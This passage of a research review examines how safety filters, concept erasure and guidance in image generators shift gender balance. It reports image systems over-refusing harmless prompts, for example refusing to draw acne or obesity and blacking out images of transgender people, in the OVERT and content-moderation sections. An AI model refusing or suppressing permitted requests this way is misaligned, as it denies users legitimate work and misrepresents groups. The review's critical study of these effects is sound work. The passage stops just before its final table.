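Other safety methods don't seem to make image models more balanced between men and women. OpenAI found that a model trained on filtered data generated fewer women for some prompts, and a large test of concept erasure found a small average shift towards men. If reducing sexual content were enough to lower gender bias, as Lee and colleagues suggested for Safe Stable Diffusion, these methods should have helped too.

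### DALL-E 2's training filter

OpenAI used classifiers to remove sexual and violent pictures from the hundreds of millions of captioned images on which it trained DALL-E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how OpenAI tested this filter directly by training two copies of GLIDE, an earlier image model, with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data.

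The filtered copy produced less explicit and graphic content, as intended. But it drew almost only men for the prompt "a ceo", while the unfiltered copy drew a smaller majority of men.

When OpenAI then compared the captions before and after filtering, "woman" had become 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The company suggests two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and the classifiers themselves may have been biased. OpenAI had also tuned the filter to miss as little as possible. The filter removed about 5% of all the images, and most of those did not break OpenAI's rules, so many of the lost pictures of women were probably harmless.

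The caption figures explain only a small part of the CEO result. If the two words had been equally common, filtering would have lowered the share of "woman" from 50% to about 48%. If women had made up 20% of the CEOs, the same removal rates would have lowered their share to just under 19%. The filtered copy drew almost no women, so the filter must have removed female executives at a much higher rate than women in general, or the model must have exaggerated a small change in its data. The example could also be partly luck, since OpenAI doesn't give the number of images.

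OpenAI's remedy was to give some of the remaining images more weight in training. Suppose a collection is half cats and half dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. Cats now outnumber dogs two to one, but counting every dog twice restores the balance. To do this without listing categories by hand, OpenAI trained a classifier to guess whether an image came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection, and weighted each remaining image $x$ by:

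$$w(x) = \frac{P(\text{unfiltered} \mid x)}{P(\text{filtered} \mid x)}$$

If the classifier gives an image an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the image counts four times. OpenAI deliberately kept the classifier weak so that it would pick up broader patterns, such as a shortage of pictures of women. A perfect classifier would learn the filter's rule and give every image that passed the filter the same weight, so the weighting would not correct the imbalance.

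After reweighting, the 14% reduction shrank to 1%, and the 6% reduction became a 1% increase. When OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered copy of GLIDE with the new weights, the model behaved much more like the unfiltered copy on the biased examples OpenAI had found earlier. In principle, this method can keep women's share steady while making their depiction less sexual, because the extra weight goes to pictures that passed the filter.

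Reweighting only undoes the bias that the filter added, and the model trained on unfiltered data already drew more male than female CEOs. OpenAI therefore added a separate technique for prompts that describe a person without naming a race or gender, such as "firefighter". According to OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2*, users were 12 times more likely to say that the images included people of diverse backgrounds after the technique was added. DALL-E 2 was still the second most gender-biased model in HEIM, so if the technique was active during that test, it did little to reduce gender bias on HEIM's prompts.

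For its next model, OpenAI loosened its general filters for sexual and violent images and combined them with narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation (*DALL·E 3 System Card*, 2023). One aim was to reduce the model's bias against drawing women. In an early trial, the people in DALL-E 3's images were mostly white, female and young. This is weak evidence that the old filter had been removing images of women, because OpenAI says that DALL-E 2 had similar tendencies, and the trial used whatever prompts its users wrote.

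### Successive versions of Stable Diffusion

In *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024), Wu, Shen and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2.1 and SDXL, released between October 2022 and July 2023. They concluded that the newer versions were safer but more biased, particularly on gender.

For the safety test, each version generated ten images for each of 1,334 prompts likely to produce unsafe images. Stable Diffusion's safety checker classified the images, and it was right 80% of the time on a sample that people had also labelled.

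The bias test used ten occupations and ten other descriptions, such as "emotional person" and "poor person", with 50 images for each prompt and version. Like HEIM's prompts, these asked for a photo of the person's face. Two classifiers labelled each person's gender, and human annotators helped settle disagreements. When there are two genders, the bias score is the same as HEIM's, which is the distance of women's share from 0.5. Because of chance, a perfectly balanced model would score about 0.056 with 50 images per prompt, compared with 0.137 with eight.

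The women's shares in this table are averages calculated from the published percentages for each prompt.

| | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 2.1 | SDXL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe images | 20.9% | 14.4% | 11.3% |
| Gender bias, occupations | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.490 |
| Gender bias, other descriptions | 0.391 | 0.357 | 0.411 |
| Women's share, occupations | 38% | 34% | 31% |
| Women's share, other descriptions | 49% | 36% | 48% |

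SDXL generated people of only one gender for eight of the ten occupations, compared with two for version 1.5. The share of men among cooks rose from 55% to 72% and then to 100%.

The change from 1.5 to 2.1 is the most relevant here, because the developers of 2.1 are known to have filtered sexual images out of its training data, while nobody outside the company knows how they filtered the data for SDXL. Over all 20 prompts, the average bias score rose only from 0.404 to 0.407 between 1.5 and 2.1, because the occupations became more skewed and the other descriptions less so. Almost all of the increase in bias came with SDXL.

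Women's share over all 20 prompts followed a different pattern, falling from 43% in version 1.5 to 35% in 2.1, then rising to 39% in SDXL. The fall in 2.1 fits OpenAI's experience with filtering. The two measures can diverge because drawing fewer women makes some prompts more balanced. For "attractive person", for example, women's share fell from 82% to 63%.

But a single prompt, "emotional person", accounts for more than half of the drop in the non-occupational group. Women made up 87% of the images for that prompt in version 1.5, 19% in 2.1 and 66% in SDXL. A filter might remove many pictures of emotional women, but the increase in SDXL suggests that some of these changes have little to do with safety.

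Filtering was only one of several changes. Version 2.1 has a larger text encoder than 1.5 and was trained on a different image collection. SDXL has a denoising network three times the size and was trained on undisclosed data. Any of these differences could change what the model generates for "chef" or "emotional person". The text encoder is an especially plausible cause, since *Stable Diffusion Exposed* found that its encoding of "person" already leaned slightly towards "man".

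HEIM's results don't fit a simple filtering explanation either. According to Wu and colleagues, the developers fine-tuned version 2.1 on less strictly filtered images. If strict filtering skewed the model's images toward men, version 2.0 should be more biased, but HEIM ranked 2.1 as more biased. HEIM used only eight images per prompt, so this result is at most a reason to be cautious about the filtering explanation.

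A clean test would compare models that differ only in their training images, as OpenAI did with GLIDE, but would count men and women over many prompts. Friedrich and colleagues have already trained suitable models for their study of unsafe training data. They used four levels of unsafe content and, at three of them, trained the model twice with different random seeds. By the end of training, the two runs at each of these three levels differed by less than half a percentage point in their unsafe output. If gender shares are equally stable between runs, counting the women and men in these models' pictures of chefs and nurses could reveal even a small effect of filtering.

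### How concept erasure edits the weights

Concept erasure starts from a finished model. One of the best-known methods, Erasing Stable Diffusion (ESD), uses two copies of it. One copy stays frozen, and the developers train the other to give a different noise estimate for the unwanted concept $c$. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Co-occurring Associated Retained Concepts in Diffusion Unlearning*, set out the rule. The new estimate should match this target, which the software computes from the frozen copy:

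$$\epsilon_\varnothing - \eta\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the estimate for an empty prompt, $\epsilon_c$ is the estimate for the concept, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the erasure. The difference in brackets is the same kind of unsafe direction that SLD computes. In the earlier example, the empty prompt gave 0.10 and the unsafe text gave 0.29. With $\eta = 1$, the target is 0.10 − (0.29 − 0.10) = −0.09, so the edited model responds to "nudity" by moving away from it. With $\eta = 0$, it would treat the word like an empty prompt.

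Many concept erasure methods mainly edit the cross-attention layers, which connect the words of the prompt to parts of the picture. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) calculates the new weights directly, without training. MACE combines a similar calculation with small trained add-ons and replaces unsafe concepts with "a person in a neutral and safe situation". Concept ablation (CA) trains the model until its output for the unwanted concept looks like its output for a related, harmless one. Forget-Me-Not (FMN) trains the model to give no attention to the unwanted word.

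All these methods are designed to leave the images for other prompts unchanged. But the model uses many of the same weights to process "nudity", "woman" and "person", so editing one concept can affect the others.

### EMMA's test of five erasure methods

Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested these five methods on 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and the seven unsafe categories from I2P. They did not test SLD, which they cite only as earlier work. They checked for bias after erasing 45 of the concepts, including all seven unsafe categories.

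Their gender measure doesn't count women and men. Instead, the researchers took 15 sets of three prompts, such as "A person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a woman" or "a man". They generated ten images per prompt and calculated:

$$\text{similarity(neutral, male)} - \text{similarity(neutral, female)}$$

A positive score means the images for "a person" look more like the images for "a man". Wei and colleagues measured similarity with CLIP, which compares what the images depict, and SSIM, which compares their visual structure.

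The table shows the results for the unsafe categories. The first column of figures is the percentage of images without the unsafe content when the prompt named it directly, and the last column is the average CLIP score over all five kinds of concept.

| Model | Free of unsafe content | CLIP score, unsafe categories | SSIM score, unsafe categories | CLIP score, all five kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
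| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 47.1% | 0.005 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| with CA | 59.5% | 0.011 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| with ESD | 80.5% | 0.007 | 0.046 | 0.011 |
| with UCE | 62.4% | 0.006 | 0.044 | 0.006 |
| with MACE | 81.4% | 0.008 | 0.054 | 0.008 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 66.2% | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.009 |
| with FMN | 66.7% | −0.002 | −0.005 | 0.000 |

Wei and colleagues conclude that erasure increases bias towards male and white people, to varying degrees. The CLIP scores for gender are consistent with this for the four methods based on version 1.4. All four models drew "a person" slightly more like a man after the unsafe categories were erased, but the differences are tiny, from 0.001 to 0.006, and are reported without margins of error. SSIM shows the opposite change for ESD and UCE.

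The evidence on ethnicity is weaker. The researchers write that ESD consistently amplifies both gender and ethnic bias, but in their CLIP results its ethnicity scores are equal to or lower than the original model's.

The methods that removed the most unsafe content did not show the largest shift towards men, though they should have if removing it caused the shift. MACE and ESD removed the most, but CA, which removed the least of the four methods, had the largest increase in its CLIP score.

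ESD's results also point to a different cause. Its CLIP score rose to 0.014 when it erased objects such as cats and clocks, twice the score for erasing unsafe categories. One example compares images of "two people riding on an elephant" after ESD erased "clock" and after it erased "cat". In both, the people resembled men more than women, and the difference was more obvious for "cat". Erasing "cat" removes no sexual content, so at least part of the shift must be a side effect of editing the weights.

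The researchers suggest that more training steps lead to more bias. ESD used 200 steps, CA 110, MACE 50, FMN 35 and UCE none. ESD and UCE fit this pattern, with the highest and lowest average scores among the methods based on version 1.4, but MACE scored higher than CA with fewer than half as many steps.

FMN seems to be the exception, since it reduced the gender score for every kind of concept, but it may have done so by damaging the model. A model that did not respond to the words "man" and "woman" would score about zero on this measure, because its male and female images would look alike. After FMN erased the unsafe categories, the model's success at drawing related but harmless concepts fell from 73.2% to 24.3%. The SSIM scores for ethnicity also fell, from 0.105 to 0.010 for Black people and from 0.126 to 0.009 for Asian people. Since several gaps shrank together, lost ability is a more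 likely explanation than fairness, particularly as FMN hardly reduced unsafe content.

### When people disappear

Some erasure methods remove people along with nudity. Kim and colleagues prompted edited models for a person, then used CLIP to check whether "person" matched each image better than 80 unrelated objects did. Images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 passed 97% of the time. The rate was 89% after ESD had erased nudity, 36% with AdvUnlearn and 11% with STEREO. The last two methods are designed to withstand deliberate attempts to recover the erased concept.

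These scores correlated well with human counts (0.905) across several erased concepts and methods. STEREO was an exception because many of its images contained figures that people could still make out but that were too degraded for CLIP to detect.

A third method, SalUn, uses unsafe pictures to learn what to erase. According to *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, it learns to associate the whole human body with nudity.

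Such damage makes gender shares hard to interpret, because images with no recognisable person can distort the result whether researchers count them or leave them out.

Kim and colleagues didn't distinguish women from men. Women may well disappear more often than men, since Gong and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion associates "nudity" almost entirely with female bodies. But a model that suppresses women doesn't necessarily draw men instead. In *Bias Redistribution in Visual Machine Unlearning* (2026), Haruna, Dauda and colleagues removed the category "young woman" from classifiers based on CLIP, which then mostly labelled the affected faces "old woman" and hardly ever "young man". Classifying images is a different task from generating them, but Stable Diffusion 1.4 does use CLIP's text encoder.

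### What this means for Safe Stable Diffusion

These results count against the general idea that less sexual content leads to less gender bias. In OpenAI's test, the filtered model was safer but generated fewer images of women as CEOs. In EMMA, most erasure methods made the images safer but slightly increased the share of men in images from neutral prompts. If Safe Stable Diffusion really is less biased at its stronger settings, the cause is probably something specific to SLD.

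Filtering the training data changes what the model learns about women in every context, including offices and hospitals. Erasure changes the model's response to certain words and is meant to preserve its response to everything else, so the prompt "a chef" should favour men as much as before. SLD leaves the weights unchanged but can weaken this effect of the prompt during generation. If HEIM's result comes from that weakening, neither filtering nor erasure would reproduce it.

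EMMA also measures something different from HEIM. HEIM scores each prompt separately, while EMMA averages across prompts, so opposite stereotypes can cancel out. A general shift towards men would worsen EMMA's score but could improve HEIM's. EMMA's example prompts describe everyday scenes, some with crowds or distant surfers, while HEIM's specify faces. So even if Wei and colleagues had included SLD and found a shift towards men, HEIM's result could still be correct.

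The closest commercial counterpart to SLD in these sources is a safeguard in DALL-E 3. When a classifier flags a finished image as racy, the system runs the prompt again and steers the new image away from content the classifier would flag. OpenAI found that harmless prompts led to suggestive images of both men and women, but the problem was particularly noticeable for women. The system therefore probably redraws women more often than men. Comparing flagged images of women with their replacements would show how often the new image still includes a woman.

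## Whose images are lost when unsafe content is suppressed?

Suppose a prompt that doesn't mention gender produces 100 images. Sixty show women, 20 of them nude, and 40 show men, 2 of them nude. A safety method could remove the nudity by clothing all 22 nude people, by replacing the nude women with clothed men and clothing the 2 nude men, or by withholding all 22 images.

| Result | Women shown | Men shown | Women's share | Distance from an even split |
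| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safety method | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10 points |
| Nude people get clothes | 60 | 40 | 60% | 10 points |
| Clothed men replace nude women | 40 | 60 | 40% | 10 points |
| Nude images withheld | 40 | 38 | 51% | 1 point |

Withholding unsafe images removes a third of the women but only a twentieth of the men. It still gets by far the best result on HEIM's bias score, which measures only how far the gender split is from even. By the same score, replacing women with men is no worse than showing the women clothed.

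Counting the people shown would reveal the missing women, but not whether the images are what the user wanted. A clothed life model doesn't fit the prompt "a life-drawing class", and a picture of a man doesn't fit a request for a woman. Tests of safety methods should therefore report women's share, the number of women and men shown, and how often the images match the request, all for the same prompts. HEIM comes closest because it scores both gender bias and alignment, but it uses different prompts for each and doesn't count the people. The same figures would be useful for other groups, since Max did well on gender in HEIM but badly on skin tone.

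### What the safety checker withholds

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) generated one image from each of 4,614 captions of web photographs, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 with its safety checker. The collection's creators had already filtered out pornography, so few if any of the captions should have called for an explicit image. The checker flagged 36 of the images.

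Captions from photographs that showed only women made up 35% of all captions but produced 52% of the flagged images. The published percentages fit a total of 31 flagged images rather than 36, with 16 from captions about women and 11 from captions about men. That is about 1.0% of the women's captions and 0.6% of the men's. If gender made no difference, women's captions would account for 16 or more of the 31 only about 4% of the time. The gap may well be real, but it is based on very few flagged images.

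It is also unclear whether the model or the checker is responsible. Stable Diffusion may draw women in more revealing ways, or the checker may judge women more strictly than men in equally revealing pictures. Garcia and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

Losses this small hardly affect women's share of the images. If each generated image showed the same gender as the original photograph, withholding the flagged images would lower that share from 45.3% to 45.2%. Filtering the training data can also reduce the number of images of women, as OpenAI found with DALL-E 2, but it leaves no withheld images to count.

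Transgender people seem to lose images more often. Ungless and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 prompts about people of many gender identities, and the safety checker blacked out images most often for "transgender". The blocked prompts included "Transgender man at a corporate event" and "A woman". The same prompt could produce three pictures and one black square, so the words alone did not trigger the block.

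DALL-E 2 refused some requests for a smiling transgender or cisgender person stroking a dog. Ungless and colleagues suspect that its filter reacted to "stroking" combined with a word about gender identity.

The models were also part of the problem. Across the three models in the study, annotators saw real or implied nudity in 12% of the images for prompts that named a trans identity, significantly more than for prompts that didn't specify whether the person was trans or cisgender. Even a checker that treated all nudity alike would therefore withhold more images of trans people. Someone who asks for a picture of a trans person is more likely than other users to get a sexualised image or no image at all.

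Ungless and colleagues asked 35 non-cisgender people, all with some knowledge of AI, to rate possible remedies. Respondents strongly disliked simple rules, such as ignoring any word for a non-cisgender identity, and most favoured training the models on more images of non-cisgender people. Ungless and colleagues didn't ask about withholding images, but they think respondents would probably have objected to that too, because many described the harm of not being represented.

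### Art, health and ordinary bodies

Nudity is not always unsafe. In *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity*, Riccio, Curto and colleagues (2024) tested three classifiers on 3,173 artistic nudes from WikiArt, an online art collection, and about 3,000 pornographic images from Reddit. They treated every artwork as safe, so they counted any flagged artwork as a mistake.

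| Classifier | Female nudes in art wrongly flagged | Male nudes in art wrongly flagged | Pornography flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NudeNet | 8.3% | 5.5% | 95.8% |
| OpenNSFW2 (Yahoo) | 35.0% | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| Private Detector (Bumble) | 7.7% | 4.5% | 72.2% |

NudeNet and Bumble's classifier made significantly more mistakes on female nudes than on male ones. Yahoo's classifier had almost equal error rates for the two, but it wrongly flagged more than a third of each, so equal error rates alone don't make a filter good. Bumble's classifier made the fewest mistakes on art, but mainly because it flags less nudity in general, as its poor result on pornography shows.

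All three classifiers flagged the same 81 artworks, and 93% of these showed at least one female body. This is higher than the roughly 80% one might expect from the collection, where female nudes outnumber male ones by four to one.

The classifiers judged existing artworks here, but developers use similar software to check generated images, and researchers use NudeNet to test whether SLD works. If a test counts every exposed female breast as nudity, a safety method would score better by removing pictures of women breastfeeding and medical illustrations of breast examinations.

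Safety guidance can also cover up ordinary parts of the body. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* compares how much each method reduces detections of breasts, genitalia and buttocks with how much it reduces detections of bare feet, armpits and bellies. SLD Medium's reduction was 12.0 percentage points larger for the sexual parts. The gap was 6.0 points with Strong and 3.8 with Max, so Max removed ordinary bare skin almost as thoroughly as sexual nudity. SalUn, a concept-erasure method, removed more of the ordinary parts than of the sexual ones.

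This measure probably exaggerates the damage. A dress that covers a nude woman's breasts will usually cover her belly too, and the gap between the two reductions has to shrink as both approach 100%. Separate figures for women and men would show whether women's bodies lose more ordinary detail than men's, but the published comparison combines them.

Commercial services more often refuse the request. *OVERT* tests these refusals with harmless prompts that look harmful and harmful versions of the same prompts. The table shows the results for its sexual-content category.

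| System | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts that led to a harmful image |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Imagen 3 | 68.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| FLUX1.1 Pro, strictest setting | 62.0% | 99.5% | 2.0% |
| DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT | 36.5% | 100.0% | 1.0% |
| DALL-E 3 through OpenAI's programming interface | 34.0% | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large with a safety checker | 7.5% | 16.5% | 6.0% |

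These systems are no longer current, and the refusal rates for harmless prompts are much higher than ordinary users would see because the researchers deliberately kept prompts that another model tended to refuse. The comparison between systems is more useful, and it shows that much of Imagen 3's over-refusal added almost no safety. Imagen 3 refused twice as many harmless prompts as DALL-E 3 did through the programming interface, but only 1.5 percentage points more of the harmful ones.

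When the researchers had a language model rephrase the harmless sexual-content prompts, refusals fell from 36.5% to 7.0% for DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT, and from 68.0% to 50.5% for Imagen 3. But only 66% of the rewritten prompts kept their original meaning, so counting only refusals would overstate the improvement.

In *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024) tried 161 prompts on five image generators. The prompts covered subjects that carry a social stigma, including illness, women's health and artistic nudity. The generators censored 24% of the 805 attempts, which is not a typical rate because the researchers chose subjects where they expected problems. Among the prompts about physical appearance, the generators most often censored "a person with severe acne" and "an obese person", neither of which is sexual or violent. People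 with acne or obesity may want pictures of people like themselves for ordinary reasons, such as illustrating a health leaflet.

### Who decides what is unsafe?

SLD's list of unsafe concepts follows the policies of commercial services, so company rules partly determine what SLD removes. Riccio and colleagues compared the guidelines of five providers in 2024 and found that all five prohibited explicit nudity and "shocking" content, but only OpenAI and Midjourney mentioned non-explicit nudity, and only OpenAI listed politics and health. Riccio and colleagues point out that what shocks people varies greatly between cultures, yet a few mostly American companies apply their rules to users everywhere.

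Schramowski and colleagues warn that techniques like SLD could be used to censor image models, and they urge anyone who uses SLD to state openly which content it suppresses.

Disclosure matters more for safety guidance than for refusals. A user who gets a black square knows that something is missing, but a user who gets a picture of a clothed woman, or of a man, may never learn that SLD changed it. Publishing SLD's list of unsafe concepts would not reveal an effect on women, since the list doesn't mention gender. A company would also have to publish how using the list changes the number of women and men in the images.

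People also disagree about how harmful individual images are. For the DIVE dataset, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (*Whose View of Safety?*, 2025) recruited 637 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, spread evenly over 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The participants rated 1,000 generated images, each shown with its prompt, from "not at all harmful" to "completely harmful". Their agreement was only 0.24, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

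Women tended to find the images more harmful to themselves than men did. A random rating from a woman is higher than a random rating from a man 55% of the time, with ties split evenly. The equivalent figure for Black and White raters is 57%.

These gaps are real but small, and they would seldom change a decision. Rastogi and colleagues simulated panels of five raters and looked for images that women would probably judge unsafe and everyone else would judge safe. They found 9 to 14 such images in each of three categories (explicit, violent and biased), which contained 250 to 450 images each. A panel without women would therefore miss some harm. But women do not share a single view of what is safe, and they agreed with one another only slightly more than they agreed with men (0.25 against 0.24).

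The choice of judge can matter more than the raters' gender. Two automated classifiers and a majority of professionally trained raters each called between 24% and 34% of the images unsafe, but all three agreed on only 9%. Whether a borderline image is suppressed may therefore depend largely on which tool a company uses.

Raters also expected the images to harm other people more than themselves. On a scale from 0 to 4, men rated the harm to themselves at 0.85 on average and the harm to others at 1.24, while women rated them at 1.08 and 1.33. If the people who write safety rules make the same guess, they may suppress more than users want. But the raters could be right about others, especially since they had all volunteered to see harmful content, which probably excluded the people such images upset most.

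For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues favoured images that had divided earlier raters, so the disagreement in it is not typical of all generated images. However, these are the images for which a safety rule has to separate safe from unsafe.

### When strong suppression is worth the cost

Weak safeguards also harm people. In the *OVERT* results, Stable Diffusion 3.5 refused few harmless prompts, but 6% of those prompts led to an image that at least two of three AI judges rated harmful. Ungless and colleagues found graphic pictures of genitalia among the images they generated, even though none of their prompts asked for nudity and Stable Diffusion's safety checker was on. Their survey respondents were also fairly dissatisfied with the option of leaving the models unchanged. Since image models sexualise women and trans people more than men, unsought sexual images are likely to hurt the same groups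 whose images the filter suppresses.

How strict a filter should be depends on the costs of its two possible mistakes. Let $p$ be the probability that an image is unsafe, $C_s$ the harm of showing an unsafe image and $C_w$ the cost of withholding a harmless one. Withholding is better when $p\,C_s > (1-p)\,C_w$, which is the same as:

$$p > \frac{C_w}{C_w + C_s}$$

If showing an unsafe image is as bad as withholding a safe one, the filter should withhold an image only when it is more likely unsafe than safe. In a drawing app for young children, showing pornography might be 99 times as bad as withholding a harmless picture, in which case the app should withhold any image with more than a 1% chance of being unsafe. A child loses little if the app can't draw a nude, but an art student or a midwife preparing a lesson could lose exactly the picture they need, so one setting is unlikely to suit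 them all.

A strict threshold can still be unfair in a children's app. Suppose the classifier gives a picture of a woman at a swimming pool a 2% chance of being unsafe and the matching picture of a man 0.5%. A 1% threshold would block the woman's picture, so children would see only men swimming. The app could redraw the woman in a wetsuit, or its developers could correct the classifier if her score is higher only because of her gender. In the opening example, dressing the nude people removes as much nudity as withholding their pictures and keeps all 60 women.

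## Can an image model be steered towards safety and gender balance at once?

An image model can be steered towards both safety and gender balance, at least partly, if developers set a separate objective for each. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, edited one copy of Stable Diffusion for both purposes. The edited model produced 58% fewer nude images than the original and a much more even mix of women and men across 35 professions. The balance came from an edit that named the two genders, while a different edit targeted nudity.

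### Fair Diffusion and the choice of target

The group behind SLD built its own balancing method, Fair Diffusion, soon afterwards. Friedrich, Brack and colleagues (2023), in *Instructing Text-to-Image Generation Models on Fairness*, describe how it works. For each image, the software in effect flips a coin. On heads it steers the image towards "female person" and away from "male person", and on tails it does the reverse. The steering is one more term on top of classifier-free guidance:

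$$\epsilon_\varnothing + s_g\,(\epsilon_p - \epsilon_\varnothing) + \gamma_{\text{fair}}$$

SLD subtracts its safety term in almost the same formula, so the software could in principle apply both safety and gender guidance at every step. The main experiment, however, concerns only gender.

The team generated 250 images of faces for each of 150 occupations with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then generated them again from the same starting noise with Fair Diffusion. The face classifier FairFace labelled the results. The team counted any share of women between 46% and 54% as fair. In the training images, 86 of the occupations leaned male and 64 leaned female. Without steering, the median share of women in each group was outside the fair range and further from an even split than in the training images. Steering with Fair Diffusion brought both medians into the fair range.

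Friedrich and colleagues report that gender balance still varied for some occupations, which is hard to see from a median. Some of this variation is unavoidable. Even if the steering worked every time, choosing the gender in 250 images by coin flip would put nearly one occupation in five outside the 46–54% range. "Dishwasher" failed because the model mostly drew the machine rather than a person.

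A user could weight the coin 70/30, or match it to the occupation statistics of their own country. For nurses in the United States, that would mean about 13% men. A model that hit this target exactly would be 37 points from an even split and score badly on HEIM's measure, which assumes an even split is correct. Friedrich and colleagues don't recommend any particular share. They point out that an advertiser might want to over-represent a group temporarily to draw attention to discrimination, and that someone with bad intentions could use the same tool to make a stereotype worse.

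Whoever runs the model also chooses which prompts to steer, by listing them in a lookup table. This matters for prompts about historical groups whose gender is known. "The signers of the Declaration of Independence" names no gender, but all the signers were men, and a rule that steered every prompt that names no gender would turn about half of them into women. An entry for "firefighter" wouldn't affect that prompt. But an entry for "soldier" could affect "a Roman legionary soldier" as well as "a soldier", so the table would need exceptions for historical settings.

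A coin flip can also only choose between two genders. The team tried adding "non-binary person" to the steering text, but this had little effect, perhaps because Stable Diffusion has learned little about the term. Gandikota and colleagues warn that editing a model to show visual features of non-binary people could introduce new stereotypes.

### One set of weights, two edits

Unified Concept Editing (UCE), one of the erasure methods that Wei and colleagues tested, calculates the new weights $W$ that minimise:

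$$\sum_{c \in E} \lVert Wc - v_c^* \rVert^2 + \sum_{c \in P} \lVert Wc - W_{\text{old}}\,c \rVert^2$$

Each $c$ is the encoded text of a concept. The first sum pulls the output for every concept on the edit list $E$ towards a target $v_c^*$. The second keeps the output for every concept on the preserve list $P$ close to its original value. The calculation takes less than a minute.

The two aims differ only in their targets. For "nudity", the target is the old output for an empty prompt. For "doctor", it is the old output for "doctor" plus adjustable amounts of "male" and "female":

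$$v_c^* = W_{\text{old}}\,(c + \alpha_m a_{\text{male}} + \alpha_f a_{\text{female}})$$

To set $\alpha_m$ and $\alpha_f$, the software generates sample images, uses CLIP to count the women and men in them, adjusts the two values, and repeats. Once a profession is within five percentage points of its target, the software adds it to the preserve list so that edits to other professions don't undo its new balance.

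Gandikota and colleagues tested the gender and nudity edits separately, then combined them in one model, where they also erased artistic styles. They report gender balance as a ratio, which the table converts into percentage points. The nudity figures come from tests on the I2P prompts.

| Version | Average distance from an even split | Reduction in nude images |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original Stable Diffusion | 33.5 points | – |
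| Gender edit only | 11 points | – |
| Nudity edit only | – | 49% |
| All edits together | 13.5 points | 58% |

Combining the edits reduced gender balance by 2.5 points and, surprisingly, removed more nudity than the nudity edit alone. The style erasure may have contributed, since editing one concept often disturbs others. The two aims did not conflict much.

This is the most direct evidence here that a model can be steered towards both aims, but it has two weaknesses. First, the gender shares come from prompts about professions and the nudity figures from I2P, so we don't know whether the nudity edit clothed or removed the women in the images it changed most. Second, CLIP both guided the gender edit and scored the result. If CLIP mislabels some women as men, the software would adjust the model until CLIP counted equal numbers of each, and the mistake would not show up in the score.

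The nudity edit probably contributed little to the balance. When Wei and colleagues used UCE to erase unsafe content without a gender edit, their measure of male bias barely changed.

UCE's balance is also fragile, because it depends on the exact words that developers edited. Gandikota and colleagues found 50% men in 100 images of "a person", but 88% in 100 images of "a successful person". When Li, Shen and colleagues (2023) added "successful" to every profession prompt in *Self-Discovering Interpretable Diffusion Latent Directions for Responsible Text-to-Image Generation*, UCE's average distance from an even split rose from 11 points to 26. For secretaries it rose from 5 points to 48, so nearly all the images showed the same gender.

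### Directions inside the network

Li and colleagues avoid this problem by leaving the prompt's wording unchanged. They look for a direction inside the denoising network that corresponds to a concept such as "female". To find it, they generate 1,000 pictures from a prompt like "a photo of a woman", add noise to them, and have the model restore them from the prompt "a photo of a person", which doesn't specify gender. The model's weights stay fixed, and only a vector (a list of numbers) added to the network's narrowest layer can change, so training encodes the missing information in that vector.

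To balance a profession, the software picks the male or the female vector at random for each image, much as Fair Diffusion does. With Stable Diffusion 1.4, this lowered the average distance from an even split across 36 professions from 34 points to 8.5. With "successful" in the prompt, the average distance was 11.5 points. Li and colleagues learned the vectors from the word "person" alone, so they didn't have to edit each profession.

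The safety vectors come from the same procedure. To get an "anti-sexual" vector, the team generated pictures of "a gorgeous person" with "sexual" as the negative prompt, then had the model restore them without the negative prompt. They also made an "anti-violence" vector. Adding both vectors lowered the share of inappropriate images on I2P from 41% to 27%. SLD alone lowered it to 20%, and SLD with the vectors lowered it to 16%. The largest proportional drop was for sexual prompts, from 15% to 9%.

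Li and colleagues report the gender and safety results separately. But they show that vectors for gender, age and race still work when added together, so a natural next test would apply a gender vector and the anti-sexual vector to the same image. Since the safety vectors already work alongside SLD, adding SLD to this test could show whether it weakens or strengthens the gender vector's effect on gender balance.

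### Safe Text Embedding Guidance

Na, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, use one mechanism that can serve either aim. During generation, the software estimates what the finished image will look like, gives that estimate a score, and shifts the encoded prompt in whatever direction raises the score:

$$c \leftarrow c + \rho\,\nabla_c\, g(\hat{x}_0)$$

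Here $c$ is the encoded prompt, $\hat{x}_0$ the estimated image, $g$ the score and $\rho$ the strength of the shift. To suppress nudity, the team used a score that falls as NudeNet's detection confidence for exposed body parts rises.

For the gender test they removed that score and put in another, which compares how well the image matches "a photo of male nurse" and "a photo of female nurse" according to CLIP:

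$$g = -\,(\text{CLIP}_{\text{male}} - \text{CLIP}_{\text{female}})^2$$

The score is highest when the two matches are equal. The team used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate 250 images of nurses and 250 of farmers at each strength. The table shows the percentage of women.

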